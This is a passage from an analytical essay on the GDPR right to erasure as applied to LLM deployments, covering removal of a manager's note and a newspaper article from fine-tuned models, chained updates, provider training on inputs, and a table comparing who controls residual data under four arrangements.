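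$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{FT}(\theta_0,\; D \setminus \{d\})$$

The base model was not trained on the note, so this is an exact removal, provided no other document in $D$ describes the quarrel. It usually takes far less computation than training an LLM from scratch. If the employer used a method that keeps the weight changes in a separate file, it can delete that file at once and use the base model until the new version is ready.

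Erasure takes more work if the employer updates the model repeatedly, starting each round from the previous version. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that every version then depends on all the earlier training data, so a request about one version affects all later ones. If the employer has fine-tuned every month since January and the note was in the March batch, a request at the end of December means going back to the February version and repeating ten rounds. If it had instead started from the base model each time, using all the documents it wanted to include, it would need to repeat only one. A company that expects erasure requests therefore has good reason to keep the base model and avoid long chains of updates.

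Fine-tuning can also happen without the employer planning it. Some AI services train on what their customers enter, which with RAG includes the retrieved text, so the note could end up in the provider's next model. Guttenberg and colleagues recommend turning this setting off, and say that training on inputs is a new purpose that needs its own legal basis. If the employer left it on, the provider would be a recipient of the note, and the employer would have to notify it of the erasure under Article 19. By then the note might be in a model that the employer cannot change.

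### Four arrangements compared

The table covers the case where the employer or developer has removed every copy and derivative from the store, Anna has a valid ground for erasure against each organisation, and the model has memorised the fact well enough for someone to extract it with reasonable effort. The last column is entirely inference, as is the column on control except where it cites a source.

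| Arrangement | What remains after the deletion | Who controls it | Is the duty to erase met? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer reaches the model through another company's service | The article's content in the developer's weights, and perhaps the note in the service's logs | The developer controls the weights. The employer controls the logs if the service only acts on its instructions. | Probably yes for the employer once the logs are clear, though it still answers for later outputs about Anna. No for the developer. |
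| The employer runs downloaded weights | The article's content in the employer's copy, in other people's copies and perhaps in derived models | The employer controls its own copy, following the EDPB and Guttenberg and colleagues. Each other holder controls its own. | Yes for the note. Probably not for the article, until the employer replaces or changes the model. |
| A developer runs its own assistant and store | The article's content in its own weights | The developer controls both the store and the weights. | No for the article. Under the French guidance, a filter may be an acceptable response if retraining is disproportionate. |
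| The employer fine-tuned a model on the stored documents | The note's content in the fine-tuned weights and any later versions, plus the article's content if the base model had memorised it | The employer controls the fine-tuned model, or a host does so on its instructions. | No for the note, until the employer goes back to the base model or repeats the fine-tuning without it. The article depends on the arrangement for the base model. |

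A valid ground for erasure against one organisation may not work against another. Anna can tell her employer that it no longer needs the note. She would more likely have to object to the developer's processing or show that it was unlawful, and the developer may have a better argument than the employer for refusing.

The second row is the most uncertain. An employer that downloads a model's weights has more control than one that rents a model, and so probably more responsibility, even if the two assistants give identical answers. That could encourage companies to rent. But running the system locally can avoid sending personal data to the online providers of large models, as the Datenschutzkonferenz points out. Local operation is clearly safer for the manager's note, but for the newspaper article it means the employer has its own copy of the weights, and so shares a problem that would otherwise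 be the developer's alone.
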